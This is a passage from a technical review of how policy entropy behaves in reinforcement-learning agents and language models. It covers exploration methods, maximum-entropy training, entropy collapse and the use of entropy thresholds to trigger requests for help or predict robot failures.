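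The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction, which reaches the goal in half of all attempts. A deterministic policy reaches at most one of the two possible goals, so half the time it fails on every attempt. A policy that chooses at random at every fork is likely to leave the correct path. The table gives the average number of attempts each policy needs.

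| Policy | 10 forks | 50 forks |
|---|---|---|
| Random at the first fork only | 2 | 2 |
| Random at the first fork, with a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later one | 5.2 | About 350 |
| Random at every fork | 1,024 | About 10¹⁵ |

The best policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats at the first fork and zero afterwards, so its average over ten forks is 0.07 nats. A policy that also has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later fork averages 0.36 nats. The best policy's average is lower because it is random only where the agent lacks the information to choose well.

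### Training agents to be random when uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues designed a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) to make agents more random where they are uncertain. It trains four PPO policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability any of the four gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. A penalty during training discourages each policy from differing much from the combined one.

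Combining policies can turn disagreement between them into entropy. Suppose two policies choose among four moves. If both give moving right a probability of 0.97 and each other move 0.01, the combined policy is the same and has an entropy of 0.17 nats. If one of them instead gives 0.97 to moving up and 0.01 to each other move, the combined policy gives right and up 0.49 each, and its entropy is 0.79 nats even though both original policies are confident.

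Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Variants of LEEP that averaged the four policies, or trained them without the penalty, did worse.

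Zisselman and colleagues later compared LEEP, PPO and their own method, ExpGen, on all 16 Procgen games, again with 200 training levels. The table shows average scores on new levels for seven of the games.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
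| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP's advantage in Maze and Heist remained, but PPO had a higher average score in 13 of the 16 games. Some of these differences were small, including the one in Dodgeball. In Miner, BossFight and StarPilot, LEEP also scored very poorly on the training levels, so it had failed to learn those games, possibly because its four policies share the practice time that PPO gives to a single policy.

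These results support the theory in games where an agent has to find its way through an unfamiliar layout, but they do not show that acting randomly under uncertainty is a good general strategy. They are also game scores, so they do not show whether LEEP's entropy rises on unfamiliar states. When Bykovets and colleagues tested several averaged policies in Atari games, the policies' entropy did not reliably rise on unfamiliar states, so LEEP's may not either.

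### Exploring without random actions

Zisselman and colleagues argue that random actions are an inefficient way to explore. An agent that moves at random in a maze often retraces its steps. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten ordinary policies to play the game and a separate exploration policy that is rewarded for reaching views unlike those already seen in the episode. On a new level, the agent follows the ordinary policies when enough of them agree on an action. When they disagree, it explores for a few steps and then checks again.

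The exploration policy transferred to new levels much better than ordinary policies. After training on 200 mazes, it scored 1.7% lower on exploration in new mazes than in the training mazes, while agents trained for reward scored 38.8% lower on the game. The researchers suggest that an agent can memorise a route to a reward more easily than a way of covering a whole maze.

This kind of exploration takes the agent to many places but doesn't require random actions. Zisselman and colleagues gave the exploration policy memory so that it could learn to explore deterministically. They also compared it with always following the wall on one side, a nearly optimal way to explore these mazes. An agent that follows this rule has zero policy entropy, even though it doesn't know where the goal is. ExpGen does randomize the number of exploration steps, to keep the agent from getting caught in a loop in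 which exploring takes it to a new square and the ordinary policies take it straight back.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) also applies the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. It shows that the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode, because those events change which environments remain plausible. For agents that sample their actions, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends basing the randomness on epistemic uncertainty.

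*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such adaptation. An agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Its training data show that the first machine pays out half the time but contain nothing about the second. A cautious agent, which penalizes uncertainty, always plays the first. An agent trained to do well on average across the plausible environments briefly tries the second machine and then commits to whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second machine is bad and much better if it is good.

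Ni and colleagues extended this approach to more realistic control tasks. Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. They describe the agent's policy during training in simulated episodes as a deterministic function of the history. Such an agent can try an unfamiliar option, learn from the result and change course while its policy entropy stays at zero.

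## How training sets the level of entropy

Entropy bonuses and similar training methods can give two agents with identical preferences very different policy entropy. They can also make one agent's entropy drift during training for reasons unrelated to whether it has a goal.

### The objective and the resulting policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

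expected reward + α × policy entropy

where α, the temperature, sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth.

For a single decision, let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a and π(a) its probability. The agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

Moving a tiny amount of probability to action a increases this total at a rate of Q(a) − α log π(a) − α. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. So Q(a) − α log π(a) equals the same constant c for every action, which gives

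π(a) = exp((Q(a) − c)/α)

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). This is the softmax of Q(a)/α, where α is the temperature.

Suppose there are two actions and one is worth 1 more than the other:

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
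| 10 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The preference is the same in every row, but entropy ranges from almost zero to almost the maximum. Raw entropy therefore can't show which of two agents has the clearer preference unless their temperatures match.

The scale of the rewards also affects entropy. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten and left α at 1, entropy would fall from 0.58 to 0.0005 nats. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* notes that reward scale changes the best maximum-entropy policy, though not the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

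In a task with many steps, Q(a) also includes α times the entropy of later decisions. An action can therefore have a high Q(a) because it leads to states where the agent can act randomly and lose little reward.

### Fixed bonuses and target entropies

PPO and A3C, an earlier algorithm that runs many copies of the agent in parallel, add an entropy bonus as a regularizer rather than as part of the goal. The bonus usually has a fixed weight and depends only on the entropy of the current decision, so an action gets no credit for the entropy of later decisions.

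Even with a fixed entropy weight, entropy changes during training because the gaps between action values change as the agent learns which actions matter. In the two-action example with α = 1, entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.09 nats if the gap grows from 1 to 4.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the usual maximum-entropy method for robots, works the other way round. The designer picks a target for average entropy, and training adjusts α to meet it by reducing

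J(α) = α × (average entropy − target)

Lowering α reduces J when average entropy is above the target, and raising α reduces J when it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes α as the multiplier on a constraint that keeps average entropy at or above the target.

With this method, average entropy barely reflects how strong the agent's preferences are. Suppose the target is 0.3 nats and the agent always faces two actions whose values differ by 1. Training settles on an α of about 0.43. If the values differed by 10, α would settle at about 4.3 and entropy would still be 0.3. PEOC's hypothesis that entropy falls as an agent improves does not apply to average entropy here, because the method holds it near the target however good the agent becomes.

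Designers can also schedule entropy to fall. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the entropy target over the course of training to make the policy less random. A drop in entropy during such a run is partly due to the schedule.

The formula for automatic tuning constrains only the average entropy, although *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) says that tuning keeps entropy close to the target "across all situations". An agent's entropy in one situation therefore depends on what else it met in training. For example, two agents might each choose between two actions and have the same target of 0.4 nats. The two actions are worth the same in half of the first agent's training decisions and in a tenth of the second's. In all other decisions, one action is worth 1 more than the other.

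| Share of ties in training | Temperature α | Entropy in a tie | Entropy in any other decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Both agents have an average entropy of 0.4 nats, but the second has more than three times the entropy of the first when they face the same decision with the same difference in value.

### States that training never visited

A fixed entropy bonus applies to the steps the agent has just played. SAC adjusts α using states from its replay buffer, a store of past experience (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Neither method measures entropy in any other state, and they influence it there only because the same network computes the action probabilities for every state.

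Suppose two policies give their two actions logits of 2.33 and 0 in every training state, for an entropy of 0.3 nats. The gap between the logits comes entirely from the features in the first policy and entirely from the biases in the second. If an unfamiliar input shrinks the features to zero, the first policy's entropy rises to 0.69 nats and the second's stays at 0.3. Both policies get the same entropy bonus in training and are equally close to the entropy target, so a designer who wants high entropy on unfamiliar inputs has to get it some other way, for example through the network's structure, as in XQCfD.

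If an agent keeps training with an entropy target after deployment and new surroundings raise its entropy, α will fall until average entropy is back where it was. The rise would fade even if the agent never learned to cope.

The temperature can also vary from state to state. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) raise it wherever two networks that predict future reward disagree, to make separate training runs produce agents that behave alike. Suppose an agent from one run values going left 0.2 higher than going right, and an agent from another run values going right 0.2 higher than going left. At a temperature of α = 0.1, the first agent goes left with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. At α = 1, these probabilities are much closer, at 0.55 and 0.45.

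Across 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variation in their scores, but it slowed learning somewhat. In an agent trained this way, entropy should be a better guide to epistemic uncertainty than in one with a single temperature, at least in states like those in the buffer. The deployed policy is still a network, though, so its entropy in other states is again extrapolated.

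### When an entropy bonus helps

Eysenbach and Levine's game against an adversary shows what protection an entropy bonus gives. Suppose the adversary picks any probability distribution q over the actions and adds −α log q(a) to the reward for action a. It can keep one action's extra reward small only by making another's large. The agent's expected extra reward is

−α Σ π(a) log q(a)

For a given policy, this is smallest when q equals π, where it equals α times the policy's entropy. Maximising reward plus α times entropy is therefore the same as maximising reward in the worst case the adversary can create.

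With two actions and α = 1, the adversary can add 0.69 to both rewards, or 0.22 to one and 1.61 to the other. Compared with the even split of 0.69 each, the uneven split makes one action 0.47 worse and the other 0.92 better. The adversary can never make an action more than 0.69 worse than it is under the even split. At α = 0.1, all these amounts are ten times smaller. The bonus therefore protects against moderate changes that hurt some actions and help others, but not against a change that makes an action disastrous. Eysenbach and Levine were careful to say "some" in the title of their 2021 follow-up, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

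An entropy bonus can also help an agent cope with new problems of a familiar kind. Zombori, Urban and Olšák (2021), in *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover*, trained a network to suggest the next step in a mathematical proof. A search program used the suggested probabilities to decide how much to explore each option. At first, the network did worse than a simpler predictor whose suggestions had higher entropy. Adding an entropy term in training greatly improved the network, and the resulting prover outperformed the best previously published system of its kind by 17.4% on a large set of problems.

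The researchers then replaced the trained probabilities with arbitrary ones that kept the order of the options and had a fixed normalised entropy. The prover did only slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from ranking the options correctly and having a suitable overall level of entropy. The trained network's variation in entropy from one situation to the next, which a monitor would rely on, added little.

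### When an entropy bonus misleads

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a small task in which a maximum-entropy agent prefers a state where it cannot get a positive reward. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1, which leads to a good state if it is negative and a bad state otherwise. It then picks a second number. In the good state, the reward is 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, the reward is always −1.

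An agent that cares only about reward should obviously go to the good state. But it has to be precise there, whereas in the bad state it can pick at random from the whole range. The entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the interval's width, which gives the following totals, ignoring a slight discount on later rewards:

| State | Reward | Entropy (nats) | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 0.5 |
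|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | log 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 | 0.20 |
| Bad | −1 | log 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.65 |

At α = 1, the bad state has the higher total of reward and weighted entropy, and the best maximum-entropy policy goes there about 58% of the time. When α is below about 0.87, the policy prefers the good state. Zhang, Chang and Gao used α = 1, and SAC's policy settled on the wrong half of the range, while PPO's settled on the correct half.

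More training would not help, because the bad state scores higher under the maximum-entropy objective. The researchers also proved that adding such traps to any task with continuous actions can make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst possible policy, while leaving the truly best policy unchanged.

Similar failures occurred in realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well with simplified physics but failed every time with realistic physics. SAC improved on both the vehicle and the quadrotor when the researchers made it ignore the entropy bonus wherever the bonus distorted the values too much. SAC did better than PPO in three other tasks. In one of them, it found a way round a wall that blocked PPO.

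These results make high entropy harder to interpret. In the bad state, the agent has maximum entropy because none of its actions makes any difference, so high entropy correctly indicates a hopeless position. But the agent got there by pursuing its training objective, and its first choice was directed. High entropy can also be harmless when actions make no difference, for example when a robot has finished its task and is waiting.

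### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 openly available models this way, without an entropy bonus. Every model's entropy dropped sharply and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

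The researchers explain the fall by which tokens training reinforces. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.325 nats. Adding 0.1 to the likely token's logit lowers entropy to 0.306, and adding it to the rare token's logit raises entropy to 0.345. More generally, for a small update,

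change in entropy ≈ −covariance of log π(a) and the change in a's logit

Models tend to assign high probability to their correct answers from the start, so this covariance stays mostly positive and entropy keeps falling. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of the entropy change is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent. The dispute is about how much each token contributes to the fall in entropy, which is itself well documented.

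Cui and colleagues also found that accuracy R follows entropy H closely, with two constants a and b fitted for each model:

R = −a exp(H) + b

This suggests that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when entropy runs out. However, the formula only describes training with no attempt to control entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its original level. Accuracy on a contest benchmark still rose and ended higher than without the bonus.

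Low entropy can hold back learning because a model that always gives the same answer has few different answers to compare. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists this loss of variety among the main concerns in recent work. Many developers therefore try to control entropy, but small changes in settings can have large effects. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 slowed the collapse in entropy, while a weight of 0.002 made entropy rise steadily late in training. Cui and colleagues, using a different setup, found that 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable and 0.01 made it explode.

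Entropy also depends on settings that have no obvious connection with it. PPO-style methods limit how far one update can raise a token's probability. Raising that limit from 20% to 28% stopped the collapse in Jin and colleagues' model and even made entropy increase. The choice of training problems matters as well:

| Training problems | Final entropy | Average accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
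| Full set, about 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| 2,538 similar problems | 0.087 | 43.3% |
| 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% |

The first and last models are about equally accurate, but one has five times the entropy of the other.

### What collapse does to later readings

After this kind of training, a model can have low entropy even when it is wrong. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave its correct answers higher probability than its incorrect ones. Training raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them. The model became more overconfident the more its entropy collapsed.

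Training also lowers entropy on unfamiliar text. The researchers measured how uncertain the model was when predicting the words of the questions themselves. This uncertainty fell more on contest mathematics, which resembled the training problems, than on general instructions, which did not. PEOC's hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction. But because entropy fell on both, an alarm threshold set before training could miss unfamiliar questions afterwards. Entropy on a question also poorly predicted whether the model would answer it correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.07.

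### The agent's own states and fixed states

An agent's average entropy depends on both its policy and the states it visits. Suppose an agent has an entropy of 0.69 nats at forks and 0.10 everywhere else. If it spends 10% of its time at forks during training, it averages 0.16 nats. If it gets held up in a new building and spends half its time at forks, it averages 0.40 nats, even though its entropy at forks and elsewhere is the same as before.

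In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) measured entropy in a way that separates these influences. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each version first learned from recordings of another model's work and then practised by reinforcement learning. Some versions learned to predict only the commands in the recordings, while others also learned to predict the computer's responses.

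The researchers computed each model's self-entropy on 200 runs that the model had produced itself. They computed fixed-state entropy on one shared set of 200 runs from the commands-only model before reinforcement learning.

| What the model learned to predict | Self-entropy before and after reinforcement learning | Fixed-state entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 0.683 → 0.716 | 0.683 → 0.719 |
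| Commands and responses together | 0.706 → 0.779 | 0.708 → 0.755 |
| Responses first, then commands | 0.704 → 0.684 | 0.711 → 0.717 |

In the last row, the model's entropy fell on its own runs but barely changed on the shared ones, where it rose by only 0.006. The fall therefore came from reaching different states rather than from becoming more decisive in the same ones.

Two of the three models also ended with higher self-entropy than they started with, so reinforcement learning does not always cause entropy to collapse. This training lasted only 135 steps and used different tasks from Cui and colleagues' experiments.

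After reinforcement learning, the model that learned commands and responses together had 0.063 more self-entropy than the commands-only model. On the shared runs, where both models saw the same inputs, the difference was 0.036, a little over half as large.

A drawback of fixed states is that those recorded from one agent can be unfamiliar to another, which might never have reached them. One control model, trained on logs unrelated to its commands, had an entropy of 0.654 on its own runs and 0.693 on the shared ones. For a single agent in new surroundings, self-entropy shows how uncertain the policy is in the states it reaches, while fixed states are more useful for finding out whether the policy has changed.

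### Equal entropy, unequal ability

After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned commands and responses together solved 24 of 89 test tasks at least once in 16 attempts, while the commands-only model solved 21. To test whether extra randomness explained the difference, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues raised the commands-only model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which brought its self-entropy to the same level as the other model's. The commands-only model solved no additional tasks at the higher temperature, and its success rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

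A stronger contrast comes from a control model trained on recordings in which the computer's responses came from other runs. Before reinforcement learning, its self-entropy was 0.702, almost the same as the 0.706 of the model trained with matched responses. But it succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts, compared with 7.9% for the other model, and after an error it repeated the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52%.

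Average entropy is not very informative, partly because it doesn't show where in a command the entropy occurs. After reinforcement learning, the commands-only model and the one that had also learned responses had similar entropy on the first few tokens of a command, but the second model had higher entropy on later ones, such as file paths and settings. In one task, this higher entropy accompanied a purposeful search. The model had to start a virtual computer that needed more memory than the default, and it tried one setting after another, including more memory, until the machine started. The other models kept issuing nearly identical commands.

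### What a fair comparison needs

An agent's entropy in new surroundings is easiest to interpret when compared with the entropy of the same trained weights in familiar surroundings. Another training run is not a substitute, because Hussing and colleagues note that separate runs of one algorithm can produce agents that behave differently even when they score alike. An earlier checkpoint is not a substitute either, because PEOC's early and late policies gave different results and reinforcement learning can remove most of a language model's entropy within a few hundred steps.

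Normalising entropy corrects for the number of options but not for the temperature used in training. The two-action agents with entropies of 0.0005 and 0.58 nats would still have very different normalised entropies, even though they have the same preference.

Entropy readings must also use the same sampling temperature to be comparable. For a choice between two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, entropy is 0.37 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.15 at 0.6. If a monitor computed one reading from the network's raw probabilities and the other from the probabilities used for sampling, it would show a large change even if the policy had stayed the same. Rules that exclude unlikely tokens before sampling can have a similar effect.

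The entropy baseline should be measured on the agent's own training states after training has finished, because averages recorded during training include many earlier policies. The full distribution of values is more useful than the mean alone because it shows how unusual a reading is. For example, a reading of 0.6 nats is unremarkable if the agent exceeds it in a fifth of its training states, but striking if the agent exceeds it in only one in a thousand. Comparing similar moments, such as forks with forks, reduces the effect of visiting a different mix of states than in training.

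An agent trained on only a few levels may have low entropy there because it has memorised them. New levels from the same generator are a useful second baseline, because they show how much entropy rises when only the scenery changes. For a language model, it is less clear what counts as a training state. The problems used in reinforcement learning are probably the best choice, because that stage can change entropy so much, but outsiders often don't have access to them.

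## Entropy as a trigger for help and a predictor of failure

Some systems compute the entropy of an agent's action probabilities at each step and compare it with a threshold. If the entropy is above the threshold, the system stops the agent, asks another model for an action, or hands control to a person.

Asking for help when entropy is high can improve results even if entropy doesn't identify the steps where help is most useful. Suppose an expert's action earns 0.05 more reward than the agent's on average, and each request reduces reward by 0.02. Asking on 20 random steps then gains 0.6 on average. To show that entropy identifies good moments to ask, an experiment has to compare entropy-triggered requests with random requests made equally often. In the CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues, random requests did better than entropy-triggered ones.

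### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 19 environments: three small grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and five robot-manipulation tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, pairs an agent that has mastered the training tasks with an expert that can do the test tasks, which involve distribution shifts such as larger grids, harder game levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. A rule determines which of the two acts at each step, so the agent can take back control from the expert.

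The score is the reward earned minus a penalty for using the expert. If the expert averages 0.1 points per step by itself, the benchmark deducts some fraction of that for each step of help. At a fraction of one half, 40 steps of help lower the score by 2 points, so the help is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2 points of reward. The final score combines results at several values of this fraction.

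Entropy was one of five scores computed from the agent's logits. The others were the highest logit, the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and a measure of the overall size of the logits. Choosing a threshold was difficult because the agent never needed help in training. The researchers therefore simulated the test on the training tasks, with a deliberately weakened agent in place of the real one and the real agent acting as the expert. They kept the threshold that scored best.

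Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a frequency chosen in the rehearsal, was one of the strong methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Two of the other logit scores, the highest logit and the gap between the top two probabilities, each gave near-optimal results in one grid world. The paper does not single out entropy for a similar result.

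Taken together, the five logit scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector from the CoinRun study, in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that an agent's own uncertainty is often a better reason to ask for help than the strangeness of its input. The comparison needs some caution because the researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings, and the paper's appendix describes the detector as asking for help when the anomaly score is low, the reverse of the main text.

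To find out how much better a trigger could be, Danesh and colleagues trained neural networks directly on the test tasks to decide when to ask for help. These networks did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, they did better with the agent's raw observations in their input than with only its internal features or action probabilities. The observations therefore contained some information about when help is useful that was hard to recover from the features or action probabilities, much as the CoinRun agent's features seemed to leave out the coin.

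YRC-Bench measures whether an agent's requests for help are worthwhile. Help can be worthwhile when the agent has lost direction, when it carries out the task clumsily, or when it is confidently pursuing the wrong goal, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

### Asking a teacher during training

SAGE uses entropy to decide when a learning agent should consult a vision-language model, a large model that takes in images and text. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, trained PPO agents that followed the model's suggestion whenever their normalised entropy exceeded a threshold, usually 0.75. The agents also learned to imitate these suggestions, and after training they acted without the model.

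SAGE works best where an agent would rarely find a reward by itself. In the game CardMaze, the agent must pick which of four cards matches a given suit, and it earns a reward only after five correct picks in a row. Random picks succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary PPO scored 0.007 out of 1, and the vision-language model playing directly scored 0, but SAGE scored 1. In LavaGap, a grid world that PPO already handled well, SAGE lowered the score from 0.945 to 0.688.

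Across six environments, the agents consulted the model on between 1.2% and 13.3% of training steps, not counting repeated situations in which they reused a stored answer. In most environments, these requests came mainly early in training, when an agent's action probabilities are still nearly equal. A fixed schedule of frequent early requests might therefore have worked as well, but the researchers tested neither that nor requests at random times. Their random control replaced the model's suggestions with random actions, which tests the quality of the advice but not its timing.

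The final test used new random versions of the same environments, so it involved little distribution shift. It also measured what the agents had learned, not whether entropy could predict anything after training.

When Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation step from their method, the agents still carried out the teacher's suggestions but scored zero on CardMaze. The researchers warn that "policies can become confident without becoming competent", so falling entropy may not be a sign of progress. They also acknowledge that high entropy may only mean that several actions are good.

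### Asking a language model in new mazes

ASK applies a similar trigger to an agent that has finished training. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested it in FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. At each step, they ran the agent's network 100 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. If the resulting uncertainty score exceeded a threshold, a language model chose the move. The model's prompt included the agent's own choice.

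The score adds two quantities. If pᵢ is the set of action probabilities from run i and p̄ is the average over all runs, they are

disagreement between runs = average of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̄)

uncertainty within runs = average of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score adds the uncertainty within runs to the disagreement between them. The log pᵢ terms cancel, leaving −Σ p̄ log p̄, the entropy of the averaged policy. Suppose half the runs give two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. The uncertainty within runs is 0.325 nats and the disagreement is 0.368, for a total of 0.693. If every run gave both moves a probability of 0.5, the disagreement would be zero, but the total would still be 0.693. ASK's trigger therefore treats the two cases alike, even though disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty.

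On new maps of the same size as those in training, ASK did not reliably help. The researchers then tested an agent trained on 8×8 maps on smaller ones, which is a real distribution shift. The table shows average reward, where 1 means the agent always reached the goal.

| Map size | Agent alone | With a 32-billion-parameter model | With a 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
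| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The gains are large, but ASK called the language model on every step of these tests, so a rule that always requested help would have produced the same moves. Monteiro and colleagues chose the thresholds by automated search, and one was only 0.12, about 9% of the maximum entropy for four actions. They did not compare ASK with random requests for help. The experiment shows that a capable language model can greatly improve a failing agent's performance, but it gives no evidence that entropy identifies when the agent needs help.

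### Token entropy in robots

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and many such models output actions as tokens, as a language model does with words. OpenVLA, for example, outputs seven tokens per step: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 intervals, or bins, so its entropy is at most log 256, or 5.55 nats.

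As with Procgen's equivalent buttons, entropy does not account for how similar the actions are. A policy split evenly between two neighbouring bins has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as one split evenly between moving far left and far right.

Other models, such as π0-FAST, are harder to interpret. It compresses a short sequence of movements into a varying number of tokens, so a token does not correspond to any one movement. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested whether π0-FAST's token probabilities could show when a robot arm needed help with toy-kitchen tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. An annotator marked a step as needing help if the robot's action did not advance the task.

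The researchers compared an entropy threshold, set to catch about 80% of the steps that needed help, with a small neural network. The network's input was four uncertainty measures, including entropy, for every token in order. The researchers set up both methods on data from familiar arrangements, then tested them on similar data and on episodes with moved or previously unseen objects.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Needed requests made | Requests that were needed |
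|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | Entropy threshold | 48% | 82% | 32% |
| Familiar arrangements | Trained network | 89% | 78% | 80% |
| Changed arrangements | Entropy threshold | 50% | 75% | 45% |
| Changed arrangements | Trained network | 69% | 43% | 73% |

The study had no random control, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how one would have performed. The robot needed help on about 27% of steps in familiar arrangements and about 43% in changed ones, so about the same shares of randomly timed requests would have been needed. With the entropy threshold, 32% and 45% of requests were needed, which is barely better, especially after the shift. Never asking for help would have been correct on about 73% and 57% of steps, a higher accuracy than the threshold's in both tests.

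The trained network did much better, so the token probabilities contain information about when the robot is making no progress. But the network also used three measures besides entropy and the order of the tokens, so its success doesn't show that entropy alone would be enough. After the shift, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that judging progress is subjective.

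### Giving more weight to shaky movements

Averaging entropy over a whole episode can hide a short, decisive problem. Suppose a failed episode of 300 steps has an entropy of 0.5 nats except for 30 consecutive steps at 2 nats, and a successful one stays at 0.7 nats throughout. The failed episode has the lower average, 0.65 nats. But its highest average over any 60 consecutive steps is 1.25 nats, compared with 0.7 for the successful episode.

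Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, used such windows to predict whether OpenVLA would fail in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They also gave more weight to entropy when the robot's movement was shaky, reasoning that uncertainty during smooth movement is mostly harmless. If a component of the action had just changed sign, for example from left to right, they multiplied its entropy by 0.9, and otherwise by 0.1. The full method fitted the window length, this weighting and the importance of each action component to past episodes.

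The table gives the AUROC for telling failed episodes from successful ones in four groups of tasks. LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks with several stages.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Reweighted average | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, reweighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
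| Full method | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Average entropy predicted failure well in one group but no better than guessing in LIBERO-10. Most of the improvement came from the windows, and reweighting alone added little. The highest entropy in an episode predicted failure less well than the average, because successful episodes also have brief spikes.

The fitted weights only partly support the idea that shaky movement matters most. The full method gave a change of direction 19 times as much weight as steady movement in Spatial and LIBERO-10, but did the opposite in Object and Goal. Much of the entropy in these episodes does seem harmless, but shaky movement does not consistently show which part is.

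Episode length could also explain some of the gain from windows. If successful episodes end when the task is complete but failed ones run until time is up, the failed ones contain more windows and so have more chances of a high maximum. Comparing episodes cut to the same length would test this.

Tang and colleagues fitted and tested the method on separate episodes from the same group of tasks, so the main results do not involve a deliberate shift. When they fitted it on Spatial and applied it to the other three groups, it still scored between 0.715 and 0.819, well above the scores for average entropy. The full method was also less useful in Object than its AUROC suggests, because its accuracy at the chosen threshold was 69%. OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of episodes there, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate.

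### Choosing what kind of help to request

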